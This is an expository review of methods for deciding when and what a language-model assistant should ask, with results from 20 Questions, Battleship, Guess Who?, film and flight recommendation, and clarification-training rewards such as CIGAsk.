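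The filter is a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. It keeps a hypothesis at full weight if an earlier answer had probability 0.25 under it, and removes the hypothesis if that probability was 0.15. Bayes' rule would reduce the weight in both cases. The filter can also discard the correct hypothesis. If a user who is thinking of a koala answers yes to "Is it a bear?", the model will probably give that answer a probability below 0.2 for a koala. Later answers cannot bring the koala back, because BED-LLM checks every newly suggested hypothesis against the whole history.

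### Results on 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues used three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. The animals range from the brown bear to the blue dragon sea slug, and the things include professions, events and mythical creatures. The researchers gave the model that generated the questions only the category, not the list of targets. They gave the target to a second copy of the same model, which answered each question without access to the rest of the conversation.

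The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. BED-LLM beat plain prompting, in which the model simply writes the next question, for every model on every set. The paper reports an average gain of 37.4 percentage points, although the 18 results in its main table average about 40. The table below gives GPT-4o's success rates in percent after 20 questions. The last four rows show versions of BED-LLM with one part changed.

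| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split, with one fixed answer per hypothesis | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the second entropy | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty measured over hypotheses | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM with the model picking the best candidate itself | 70 | 50 | 42 |
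| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Without the filter, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and target set. GPT-4o's success on animals, for example, fell to 25%. Calculating the best question can evidently hurt performance when the list of hypotheses is bad.

GPT-4o scored 70% when it was given the same kind of candidate questions as BED-LLM but judged for itself which was most informative. Calculating this explicitly, as BED-LLM does, added 23 points. Language models seem to be good at supplying the parts of this calculation, such as possible animals, sensible questions and the likely answer for a given animal, but much worse at combining them.

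Most of the improvement does not depend on the second entropy. The even-split method, which uses the same filter and the same way of proposing questions, already gains about 25 points over plain prompting on average across the 18 combinations. The full calculation adds about 15 more. With 100 targets, each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the 5-point difference between BED-LLM and the version without the second entropy on animals could be chance. The 22-point difference on celebrities is too large to plausibly be chance. Perhaps questions about celebrities have unknowable answers more often than questions about animals do.

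The "things" set was the hardest for most models. BED-LLM can only find a target that the model lists, and "things" is a much wider category than "animals". The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose only from 10% to 26% on this set.

When the model predicts an answer, BED-LLM gives it only the person and the question. Adding the earlier questions and answers lowered the success rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though mostly by a few points. If the person is known, the history is irrelevant to the answer, and it seems to distract the model.

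BED-LLM's gains may be smaller in other settings. When Qwen2.5-72B had 50 questions instead of 20, BED-LLM stayed ahead of the other methods but by less, so part of its advantage is needing fewer questions. The six models tested are also old by now, and newer ones may benefit less. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that explicit calculation helped GPT-4o-mini less than the weaker GPT-3.5, although BED-LLM helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-4o-mini. The method is also slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found that their reimplementation took 25 to 36 times as long as a model they had trained to ask questions. On animals, it also did worse than a 14-billion-parameter model without that training.

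### Answerers who think differently, and film preferences

In the main tests, the model that predicts the answers is a copy of the model that gives them. This makes BED-LLM look better than it would with a real user, because its predictions match the answerer's habits, including its mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated the game with different models asking and answering, and BED-LLM still did better than plain prompting and the even-split method. This is some evidence of robustness, but two language models probably still resemble each other more than either resembles a person who is unsure of the answer.

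They also tried recommending films, a task in which the user's intent is less definite. They took ratings by 200 people from the MovieLens dataset, and a language model turned each person's ratings into a paragraph describing their taste. Another model used that paragraph to play the user. The assistant could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and then recommended ten films. The simulated user rated each film from 1 to 5.

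The hypotheses here are whole paragraphs, so BED-LLM used fewer, at least five, and compared eight questions at a time. Its recommendations were rated higher than those from plain prompting. The advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions, probably because an ordinary question about favourite genres is already good. The advantage was clearest when the assistant and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

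The version without the second entropy did no better than plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about taste in films. The test is weaker evidence than the one for OPEN, because language models wrote the tastes, answered the questions and judged the films. But it measures something closer to what an assistant is for, since the score depends on the recommendations and not on identifying the paragraph.

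### Choosing a question and deciding to stop

EIG ranks the candidate questions but doesn't determine when to stop asking. As long as the remaining hypotheses lead to different answers, some question has a positive EIG. BED-LLM stops when it guesses correctly or reaches its limit, which is 20 questions in the game and five in the film test. Earlier systems also had preset limits. Hu and colleagues set a maximum number of turns, and people using OPEN had five minutes.

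Kobalczyk and colleagues write the usefulness of a question as its expected information gain minus a cost. In their experiments, however, every question has the same cost, so it doesn't affect which question ranks best, and the number of questions is fixed. They say future work should address how to recognise that a request needs clarifying and how to decide when the assistant has asked enough.

A developer could add a minimum, such as stopping when the best question has an EIG below 0.1 bits, but this would have the same defect as a confidence threshold. In the example of the two Sams, any minimum below one bit would still allow the nearly worthless question about the file format. Subtracting a penalty for the user's time from EIG would mean deciding how many bits a minute of that time is worth, and the right number depends on what the assistant will do with the answer.

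Leaving the decision to the model has problems too. Huang and colleagues built logic puzzles with a known number of missing facts. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information to settle the answer. A generous fixed budget prevents this early stopping but leads to needless questions whenever the request was already nearly clear.

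## Collaborative Battleship: people, language models and a Bayesian rule compared

BED-LLM keeps asking until it guesses correctly or reaches its limit. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) added a rule for deciding on each turn whether to ask or act. They tested it on a version of the board game Battleship and also had people play it.

Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8×8 grid. One player, the Captain, has 40 shots to sink them all. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a question, which is allowed up to 15 times per game. The Spotter can only answer yes or no, since otherwise the Captain could ask where all the ships are.

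A question doesn't use up a shot, and only shots count towards the score. But asking now leaves the Captain with one question fewer for later, when it might be more useful. The Captain has to hit every ship square eventually, so only misses are wasted. The Captain should therefore take a nearly certain shot and save the question, but should usually ask when the best square is probably water.

### From a board to a decision

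A program could list all of the roughly one billion valid boards, but running every candidate question on every board would take too long. Grand and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen, and give them equal weights. They assume each answer has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, so after each answer the program multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

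BED-LLM's filter can permanently discard the correct hypothesis, but here a wrong answer only leaves the correct board with a ninth of the weight of each board that fits that answer. One later answer that fits the correct board but not the others makes their weights equal again.

To score questions, a language model writes up to ten candidates and translates each into a short Python function that takes a board and returns yes or no. "Does row F contain any part of a ship?" becomes a check of the eight squares in that row. The program runs the function on every sampled board and adds up the weights of the boards that return yes, which gives the probability p that the true answer is yes. If the Spotter is wrong with probability ε, the expected information gain is

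$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. As in BED-LLM, the second entropy is the uncertainty that would remain in the answer even if the Captain knew the truth. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, so no question can yield more than 0.53 bits. A question that divides the boards evenly reaches this maximum. One with a 20% chance of a yes yields 0.36 bits, and one whose answer the Captain already knows yields none.

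Because ε is the same for every question, the ranking depends only on how evenly a question divides the boards. Unlike BED-LLM's formula, this one therefore can't score a question lower for being vague. This is a weakness, since human Spotters answered 93% of simple questions correctly but only 82% of those with vague words such as "close". Grand and colleagues suggest estimating ε for each Spotter, which would help with careless Spotters but not with vague questions.

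Choosing a shot is simpler. For each hidden square, the program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there, and it fires at the square with the highest total.

To decide between asking and shooting, the program takes the question with the highest EIG and works out how good the Captain's best shot would be after each answer. Suppose square A has a 0.4 chance of holding a ship, square B has a 0.3 chance, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A yes would change the chances to 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and a no would change them to 0.1 and 0.5. The Captain would fire at A after a yes and at B after a no, so the average chance of a hit would be 0.6. The program multiplies this by a discount of 0.95 and compares the result with the best chance available now. Here 0.57 is higher than 0.4, so the program chooses to ask.

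This is the value of information with one-step lookahead, where a hit is worth 1 and a miss 0. The question is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the discount acts as a cost of asking, here 0.03. Grand and colleagues chose the discount by hand. (The formula in their paper averages the chance of a hit over the answers for one fixed square, which would always give back the current chance and so never favour asking. Their program must pick the best square separately after each answer, because it asked almost 15 questions per game.)

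The method therefore uses EIG to choose the question and VoI to decide whether to ask it. It never checks whether another candidate question would improve the next shot more.

### How well people played

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and paired them up. Each pair played six games, taking turns as Captain, for a total of 126 games on 18 boards. Players earned a 20-cent bonus for each hit and lost 10 cents for each miss.

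On average, a human Captain asked 8.2 questions and fired 28.3 shots, of which 47% hit. The average question yielded 0.35 bits, about two thirds of the maximum. "Is orange vert?" yielded 0.52 bits in the position where a player asked it, while "one in the bottom left corner?" yielded only 0.12. Only 3% of questions had an answer the player could already have worked out. Pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better (rank correlation 0.68 across 21 pairs), but this may partly be because more careful players did both.

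A program that never asked questions and always fired at the most probable square did about as well as people, needing 28.8 shots and hitting with 46% of them. Eight questions therefore helped people about as much as tracking the probabilities accurately helps a player who asks nothing, so the human average is a fairly low standard. In MIT's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), co-author Valerio Pepe says that expert players are still hard for any of the models to beat.

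People also did things that the rule can't represent. About two fifths of their questions depended on earlier turns or on interpretation, such as "Is it in either row c or e?" One Spotter falsely said yes when asked if the orange ship was vertical, and the Captain then fired at a square that held part of the green ship. Grand and colleagues call the false answer "benevolent lying". The rule would treat it as an ordinary mistake and give more weight to the wrong boards.

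### A weak model with the rule and a strong model without it

Grand and colleagues tested Meta's small model Llama-4-Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 as Captain. Each version of the Captain played 54 games on the boards that people had used, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The Captains did not play each other. The win rates come from comparing their games on the same board afterwards, counting the Captain that sank all the ships in fewer shots as the winner.

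| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Shots that hit | Wins against people | Wins against GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 47% | – | 26% |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | 46% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 14.9 | 0.24 | 26% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama, calculated questions | 14.8 | 0.47 | 28% | 11% | 1% |
| Llama, calculated shots | 14.3 | 0.27 | 54% | 62% | 41% |
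| Llama, calculated questions and shots | 13.9 | 0.48 | 60% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama, full rule | 15.0 | 0.49 | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-4o alone | 14.1 | 0.30 | 31% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, full rule | 15.0 | 0.51 | 66% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 alone | 8.0 | 0.47 | 57% | 74% | – |

Better questions alone hardly helped Llama, the small model. Calculating the EIG almost doubled the information its questions yielded and nearly eliminated redundant ones, which had been 18.5% of the total. But the share of shots that hit rose only from 26% to 28%, because Llama could not turn the answers into good shots. When the program chose the shots, Llama beat people 62% of the time even with its mediocre questions, and 78% of the time with the better ones. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that some failures in 20 Questions come from poor use of the answers.

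The ask-or-shoot rule made the smallest difference. It raised wins against GPT-5 from 59% to 67% for both Llama and GPT-4o. With 54 games for each version, a change of that size could be due to chance, though both models improved. The rule also changed how many questions they asked. GPT-4o went from 11.6 to 15, so some of its gain may come from asking more, rather than at better moments. The rule did affect timing. Without it, Llama used up its questions at the start of the game, while people and GPT-5 asked several early and kept some for later.

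Calculated questions and shots raised GPT-5's hit rate only from 57% to 57.5%, and Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something similar internally. They didn't test the ask-or-shoot rule with GPT-5 because of the expense. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve, the rule may be useful mainly for making cheap models good enough.

Across all 54 games, tokens cost $1.44 for Llama with the full rule, $50.82 for GPT-4o with the full rule, and $143.83 for GPT-5 alone. The rule added only 24 cents to the cost of Llama alone. Scoring is cheaper than in BED-LLM because the language model writes only one function per question and ordinary code does the rest.

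Llama beats GPT-5, however, only if a question counts as less than about a quarter of a shot. With the full rule, Llama needed 21.0 shots to GPT-5's 22.8, but it asked seven more questions. If a question counted as a full shot, the program that never asks would beat every Captain in the table, with a total of 28.8 turns against 30.8 for GPT-5 and 36.0 for Llama.

An assistant's question could quite plausibly be that much of a burden to a busy person. A developer could adjust the rule for this just by lowering the 0.95, but Grand and colleagues report results only for that value, so they don't show how well the rule performs when questions are burdensome.

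### Guess Who?

The second game has a list of 100 characters with traits such as hair colour, hats and glasses. The player asks eight yes-or-no questions and then makes one guess. GPT-5 again answered the questions. A language model, rather than a Python function, read the list and marked which characters fitted each question.

Llama's success rate rose from 30% to 72% when both its questions and its guesses were chosen by calculation, and GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 90%, over 60 games for each version. For GPT-4o, choosing only the questions by calculation gave 73% and choosing only the guess that way gave 67%, so better questions helped here even when the model made its own guess.

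This supports the method for choosing questions but doesn't test when to ask. With one guess and no penalty for asking, the player should always use all eight questions, so Grand and colleagues left out the ask-or-shoot rule.

The game also gives some evidence that the assumed error rate need not be accurate. The reported EIG figures stay just below 0.53 bits, which implies that the method again assumed one wrong answer in ten. Eight answers with that error rate could provide at most 4.2 bits, but picking the right character out of 100 nine times in ten takes at least 5.5, so GPT-5's answers must have been more accurate than assumed. The mistake did little harm because, when every question has the same error rate and every character starts out equally likely, the best guess is the character that contradicts the fewest answers, whatever the rate.

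### What the rule needs from the world

The calculation works as well as it does because Battleship is unusually well specified. Grand and colleagues hand-wrote the program that generates valid boards, and they knew how the real boards had been chosen. Almost any clear question has a definite answer on a given board, and the rules of the game determine the value of a shot.

Requests to an assistant usually lack all of this. If a traveller asks it to book a flight to London, a search might return 60 flights, and a program can easily check which ones leave before noon, much as in *Guess Who?* But the search results don't include the traveller's tolerance for layovers or how much more they would pay to avoid one, and the traveller may not know until they see the options. A rule could still choose questions that divide the 60 flights evenly, but it would be treating every flight as equally likely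 to be the right one.

Translating questions into code can also introduce errors, even in Battleship. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models as Spotters on 931 questions that people had asked. Having the models reason and then write a program, instead of answering directly, raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points. But even when writing programs, GPT-4o got 95% of simple questions right and only 79% of those that needed context or interpretation, compared with 92% for people on the latter. One sample program in the paper checks column 5 for undiscovered ships when it should check row E. Another, for "is it in either row c or e?", ignores both rows and only tests whether any horizontal ship is left to find. Errors like these would also distort the scores of a Captain's candidate questions, and nothing in the calculation would reveal them. A developer could still find them by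 reading the code, which isn't possible with a model that gives only a yes or no.

Outside researchers have pointed to similar limits. Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry, says in Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* that understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part of a search. Robert Hawkins, a linguist at Stanford, argues in the MIT article that the main bottleneck is the reasoning needed to make the most of people's answers, more than calculating optimal questions.

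Grand and colleagues propose that a model could learn to generate possible states of the world when nobody can write the generator by hand. The quality of the rule's decisions would then depend on how good that generator is. BED-LLM's poor results without its filter show how much this can matter.

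## Weighing a question against its cost: the rule of Dong and colleagues

In Battleship every hit is worth the same, and the discount for asking was fixed at 0.95. Dong and colleagues varied both the stakes and the cost of asking. Their method prompts a language model for probabilities and uses them to calculate the value of information (VoI), so it needs no training.

### How the assistant reaches a decision

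In one task, the assistant recommends a flight. It sees which of three flights a user chose in each of five earlier rounds, and must then pick one of three new flights for the same user. Each flight has eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline. The assistant goes through these steps before it asks or acts.

1. For every feature, the model states the probabilities that the user wants it lower, wants it higher or doesn't care.
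2. The model writes multiple-choice questions, each about one aspect of the user's preferences.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each possible preference would answer. A program weights these predictions by the belief, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the program adds the imagined exchange to the history and prompts the model to state its belief again.
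5. From the restated beliefs and the probabilities of the answers, the program calculates the question's VoI.
6. If the highest VoI is greater than the cost, the assistant asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it recommends a flight.

In the fourth step, the model rereads the conversation and writes new numbers, whereas the Battleship program updated its belief with Bayes' rule, by multiplying weights. The model can therefore take into account whatever an answer implies, but nothing ensures that the new numbers are consistent with the old ones.

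### Four tasks and four rivals

The second task is 20 Questions with a list of 100 animals, where a correct guess is worth 1. The third is medical diagnosis, where the assistant starts from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient and has to choose one of 15 diseases. A correct choice is worth 10. The fourth uses WebShop, a simulated online shop. Dong and colleagues removed details from the shopping requests, so a request for a medium red Adidas t-shirt might become "buy a t-shirt". GPT-4o scored each purchase from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the product the full request described.

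Dong and colleagues ran the tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the VoI rule with four alternatives. One never asks, one always asks a fixed number of questions, one prompts the model to ask if it isn't ready to answer, and one uses a confidence threshold. Unlike LookOut's thresholds, this one was not derived from utilities. They tried several settings and compared VoI with whichever scored best, which favours the alternatives because a developer would not know the best setting in advance. Unlike Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, they did not include a model trained to ask.

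### What the rule gained

Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but they don't list the 20. Their appendix and a separate test of different costs cover 15 combinations of model, task and cost. VoI is behind in five of them, though two of the gaps are only 0.01 and 0.02.

The test of different costs used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal game and medical diagnosis combined.

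| Cost of a question | Best rival | Rival's total | VoI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The figures in the appendix show that each total adds the average result of ten animal games to that of one medical case, so perfect answers without any questions would score 20. The largest lead, 1.36 at a cost of 0.05, is therefore about 0.12 per conversation. The 1.36 lead may be an overestimate, because for the same model, tasks and cost, the appendix lists VoI at 4.05 and the best rival at 3.79, a lead of 0.26. It also lists never asking at 0.70 instead of 0. Dong and colleagues don't explain these differences.

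With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, VoI scored 14.14. The paper compares this with 11.49 for the best threshold, but always asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40. At a cost of 0.05, VoI scored 0.77 higher than the best rival, partly because each rival used a single setting for both games. Tuning the rivals separately for animals and diseases would have reduced the lead to 0.11. That is still a good result for VoI, which used no tuning.

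### Why it should not have lost to never asking

An assistant that looks only one question ahead should still do at least as well on average as one that never asks, provided its probabilities are right. It asks only if acting after the answer, minus the cost of asking, is better on average than acting immediately. Once it has the answer, it either acts, which gives that better average, or asks again because another question improves the average further. Looking only one question ahead can, however, make the assistant ask too little.

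The total of −0.96 at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that Gemini's estimates overvalued the questions. Chance could explain part of this result, since a single medical case is worth 10 points. But the appendix shows the same problem at a lower cost when the two games are separated. The table below gives the net score per conversation at a cost of 0.05.

| | Animals: correct | Questions | Net score | Diseases: correct | Questions | Net score |
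|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask (either model) | 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 6% | 0 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with VoI | 74% | 11.5 | 0.17 | 78% | 8.0 | 7.40 |
| Gemini with VoI | 15% | 4.2 | −0.06 | 50% | 7.0 | 4.65 |

Gemini's questions cost an average of 0.21 per animal game, and it was right 15% of the time, so it would have done better to guess immediately. This doesn't show in the combined total because Gemini gained so much on diseases.

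In the animal game, the rule should have ruled out even the first question. An immediate guess is right about 1 time in 100. The model can predict three answers, "yes", "no" and "maybe", so one question leads to at most three different guesses and a success rate of at most 3 in 100. The question's one-step VoI is therefore at most 0.02, well below its cost. Both models asked anyway, so they must have calculated a much higher value.

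This mistake helped GPT-4.1. One-step lookahead undervalues early questions in a guessing game, and overestimating their value partly cancelled that error, so GPT-4.1 earned 0.17 per game instead of 0.01. At 0.05 per question, seven perfectly chosen questions would identify the animal for a total of 0.35, so asking is worthwhile. At 0.20 per question, the seven would cost 1.40, more than the animal is worth, so there is no such error for the overestimates to offset.

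The right policy at 0.20 is to guess the animal and keep questioning the patient. If Gemini had done this, with the accuracy and number of medical questions shown in the table, it would have scored about 3.7. VoI is meant to distinguish low stakes from high ones, so the failure comes from the estimates, not the principle.

### What people can read and change

The method records its belief, the utilities, the cost and the score of each question. Dong and colleagues print part of this record for two games with a cost of 0.05. In the medical game, the assistant was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. A method that stops at a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have given that diagnosis, which was wrong. But the best next question still had a VoI of 0.70, because a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The assistant kept asking until the value fell to 0.04, after the thirteenth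 question, and then correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions, with 55% confidence in an alpaca, because another question was worth only 0.05. The threshold method reached the same answer after 17 questions.

An auditor could also have found the overvaluing here. After the first answer in the animal game, the model's confidence in its best guess was 5%. A next question with three possible answers could raise the chance of being right to at most 15%, so it was worth at most 0.10. The recorded value is 0.26. If the 5% is the belief used in the calculation, 5% and 0.26 can't both be right.

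The utilities are equally easy to question. A wrong diagnosis scores 0, the same as a wrong guess about an animal, although it could harm a patient. Someone could add a penalty for wrong diagnoses and an option to refer the patient to a doctor, and the assistant would then need more certainty before naming a disease.

In the flight task, users could correct the model's beliefs themselves. A traveller shown a 0.8 probability that they want fewer stops can reply that stops don't matter. But the prompts ask about each feature separately, so the beliefs can't represent someone who accepts a stop only if it saves a lot of money. Dong and colleagues did not test whether users would understand these numbers or want to see them. They say that users should remain free to decline a question.

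Raising the cost of a question sometimes has little effect on how many questions a model asks. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini went from 8.5 questions to 4.2 in the animal game, and GPT-4.1 went from 1.5 to 0.8 when asking about flights. But in the animal game GPT-4.1 went only from 11.8 to 11.5. The paper calls the method parameter-free, but somebody has to choose the cost and the utilities. These are still easier to discuss than a confidence threshold, since a user can say how annoying a question is.

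### Whether to trust the probabilities

Readable probabilities are useful only if they are roughly accurate. Dong and colleagues checked calibration by counting how often the answer the model rated most probable was correct. They found the models reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diseases.

This check covers only one quantity in the calculation. VoI also depends on the predicted answers and on the beliefs the model would state after each imagined answer. A model could be well calibrated about its current best guess and still overestimate how much the next answer will help, which would fit the results on animals.

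Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs average out to the present one. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure how far language models depart from rational updating. A model that restates its belief from scratch can easily violate this property. Suppose the model gives Lee a probability of 0.7 and the assistant considers asking whether it is raining. If the model restates the probability as 0.8 after both an imagined "yes" and an imagined "no", the program calculates that the question is worth nearly 0.1 points, although the weather is irrelevant to which Sam the user means.

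Models sometimes become more confident after learning nothing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, inserted empty exchanges such as "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." into guessing games. One measure of confidence, the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, rose by 14.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B in a game about cities. Confidence stated in words changed less, rising in some cases and falling in others, but it was badly calibrated, with average errors of 48 to 68 points across four open models in 20 Questions. These models are older than the ones Dong and colleagues used, and both sets are now old.

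Users can also push a model's confidence in the wrong direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, replied to a small Llama model's answers with persuasive objections. Its calibration error rose by 10 to 20 points and it became more overconfident. An assistant with this flaw would stop asking too early when a user is insistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that belief updates become less Bayesian as an interaction gets longer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) found substantial errors in GPT-5.2 and two other recent models when the evidence came with irrelevant material.

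Models update their beliefs much better when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play 20 Questions and compared their stated beliefs with what Bayes' rule would give from the same models' predictions of individual answers. Without reasoning, the two soon diverged, and the models gave the right animal a probability more than 30 points lower than a program using Bayes' rule did. With reasoning, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for about ten questions.

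They also found that when they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability, for example by adding up to more than 1. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke these rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. Dong and colleagues request each feature's probabilities separately in their flight prompts, so putting the imagined answers side by side in one conversation might reduce the error. Filbry and colleagues think reasoning models may no longer need a strict procedure like BED-LLM's, but would still keep an explicit belief that people can inspect.

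A developer could instead apply Bayes' rule directly. The method already has the model predict how each kind of user would answer, which is all the rule needs. No question could then gain value without providing information. But those predictions may be wrong too. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models' own non-Bayesian updates often led to better results than exact calculation from their stated probabilities. They take this as a sign that the probabilities describe the world badly.

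A strong model's stated probability is a good guide to how it would act. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and most asked for a decision, often with stated costs for each kind of mistake. For the best models, one stated probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For weak models it captured much less.

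The strongest model whose decisions Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, also switched from one decision to the other close to the point that the stated costs implied. A model like that might weigh costs sensibly without a separate program. But they tested single decisions, with no option to ask a question first.

### Closed questions and a fixed price

Dong and colleagues acknowledge two main simplifications. They say they used predefined questions so they could test the choice between asking and acting separately from the skill of writing questions, although their printed prompts for animals and diseases have the model write five new questions each turn. Each question also has a short list of possible answers, because the program has to average over every answer. The program therefore can't score an open question such as "What matters most to you about this flight?", which might tell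 the assistant more than any multiple-choice question.

The other simplification is that every question costs the same, so ten cost ten times as much as one. Dong and colleagues regard this as a first approximation and note that the rule could use any cost function. Real costs probably depend on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a study by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the timing of an interruption affects the results of a task. It adds that decision-theoretic methods for asking predict an effect of timing but do not measure it.

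A cost that rises with each question would be simple to add, but one-step lookahead would count only the cost of the next question and ignore that asking it raises the cost of every later one. Two questions in one message probably burden the user less than two separate interruptions, and a rule that scores questions one at a time can't take advantage of that either.

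## Policies trained to ask: CIGAsk and self-play with a stated price

A learned policy doesn't need the repeated prompting or closed questions of Dong and colleagues' rule, because the trained model just writes its next message. Training can also improve how the model uses the reply, which was the weak point of several models in 20 Questions and Battleship. It is hard to find a reward that teaches a model both what to ask and when.

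### Rewarding good questions

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for training a language model to ask questions. GPT-4 invented 110 people and wrote an ideal reply for each of them to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Mistral-7B, a small language model, then held ten short conversations about each request with another model that played the person. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made GPT-4's reply most probable according to the original Mistral-7B, fine-tuned the model on the questions in that conversation, and repeated the process.

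After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of the tasks. When the original model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57%, so learning to use the answers, not just asking better questions, accounted for much of the improvement. The training method doesn't teach a model when to ask, because the researchers ended each conversation after one, two or three exchanges, chosen at random.

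Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, can reward each question directly. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate every question for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and gave no reward for completing the task. Training still raised the share of dialogues the model completed in MultiWOZ, a test that includes restaurant bookings, from 25.6% to 46.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.0 completed 44.1%.

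Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, replace the general rating with a checklist. Their benchmark, AskBench, removes facts from complete questions, such as the age and medical history of a patient with chest pain, and records what is missing. They use similar lists in training, where the reward is 1 for a question that targets all of the missing facts, 0.8 for one that targets some of them, −0.8 for one that targets none, and −2 for answering too early.

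Neither reward accounts for the user's time. If two facts are missing, one question about both earns 1 under the checklist, while two separate questions earn 0.8 each. If training adds these rewards, the model gets a higher total by asking twice. The SpeakRL formula gives full marks only to replies that include a question, so it does little to teach a model when to answer directly.

### How CIGAsk separates what to ask from when

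*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that uses one reward for how useful a clarifying question was and another for whether the model should have asked at all. The main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and documents. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

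During training, GPT-4o plays the user. Its prompt contains the precise question the user had in mind and an instruction to reveal only the detail the assistant asks for. The assistant can ask up to three questions before it answers. Its answer gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the words match those of the correct answer.

Each question earns a reward for counterfactual information gain (CIG). A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer y* twice: once with the whole conversation h, and once with the user's latest reply u left blank. The gain is

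$$\mathrm{IG} = \ln P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h) - \ln P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid h \text{ without } u).$$

Suppose the frozen model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct figure, 73,260, when the reply is blank. The assistant asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 0.9. The gain is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, and the reward for the question is 0.3 times that, or 0.24. Without the training, the model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeated the request, and the model then gave an incorrect total. The reward for that question would be zero.

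CIG measures information about the correct answer, not about the user, so a question about an irrelevant preference scores zero. This avoids the main objection to expected information gain (EIG), which Kriz and colleagues use as their training reward. Unlike the value of information (VoI), CIG scores only the reply the user actually gave, and the averaging over possible replies happens across many training conversations. CIG is also logarithmic, so a reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2% scores the same as one that raises it from 45% to 90%, although the first would rarely change what the assistant does.

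The reward for when to ask depends on a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. For an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. For a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for answering directly.

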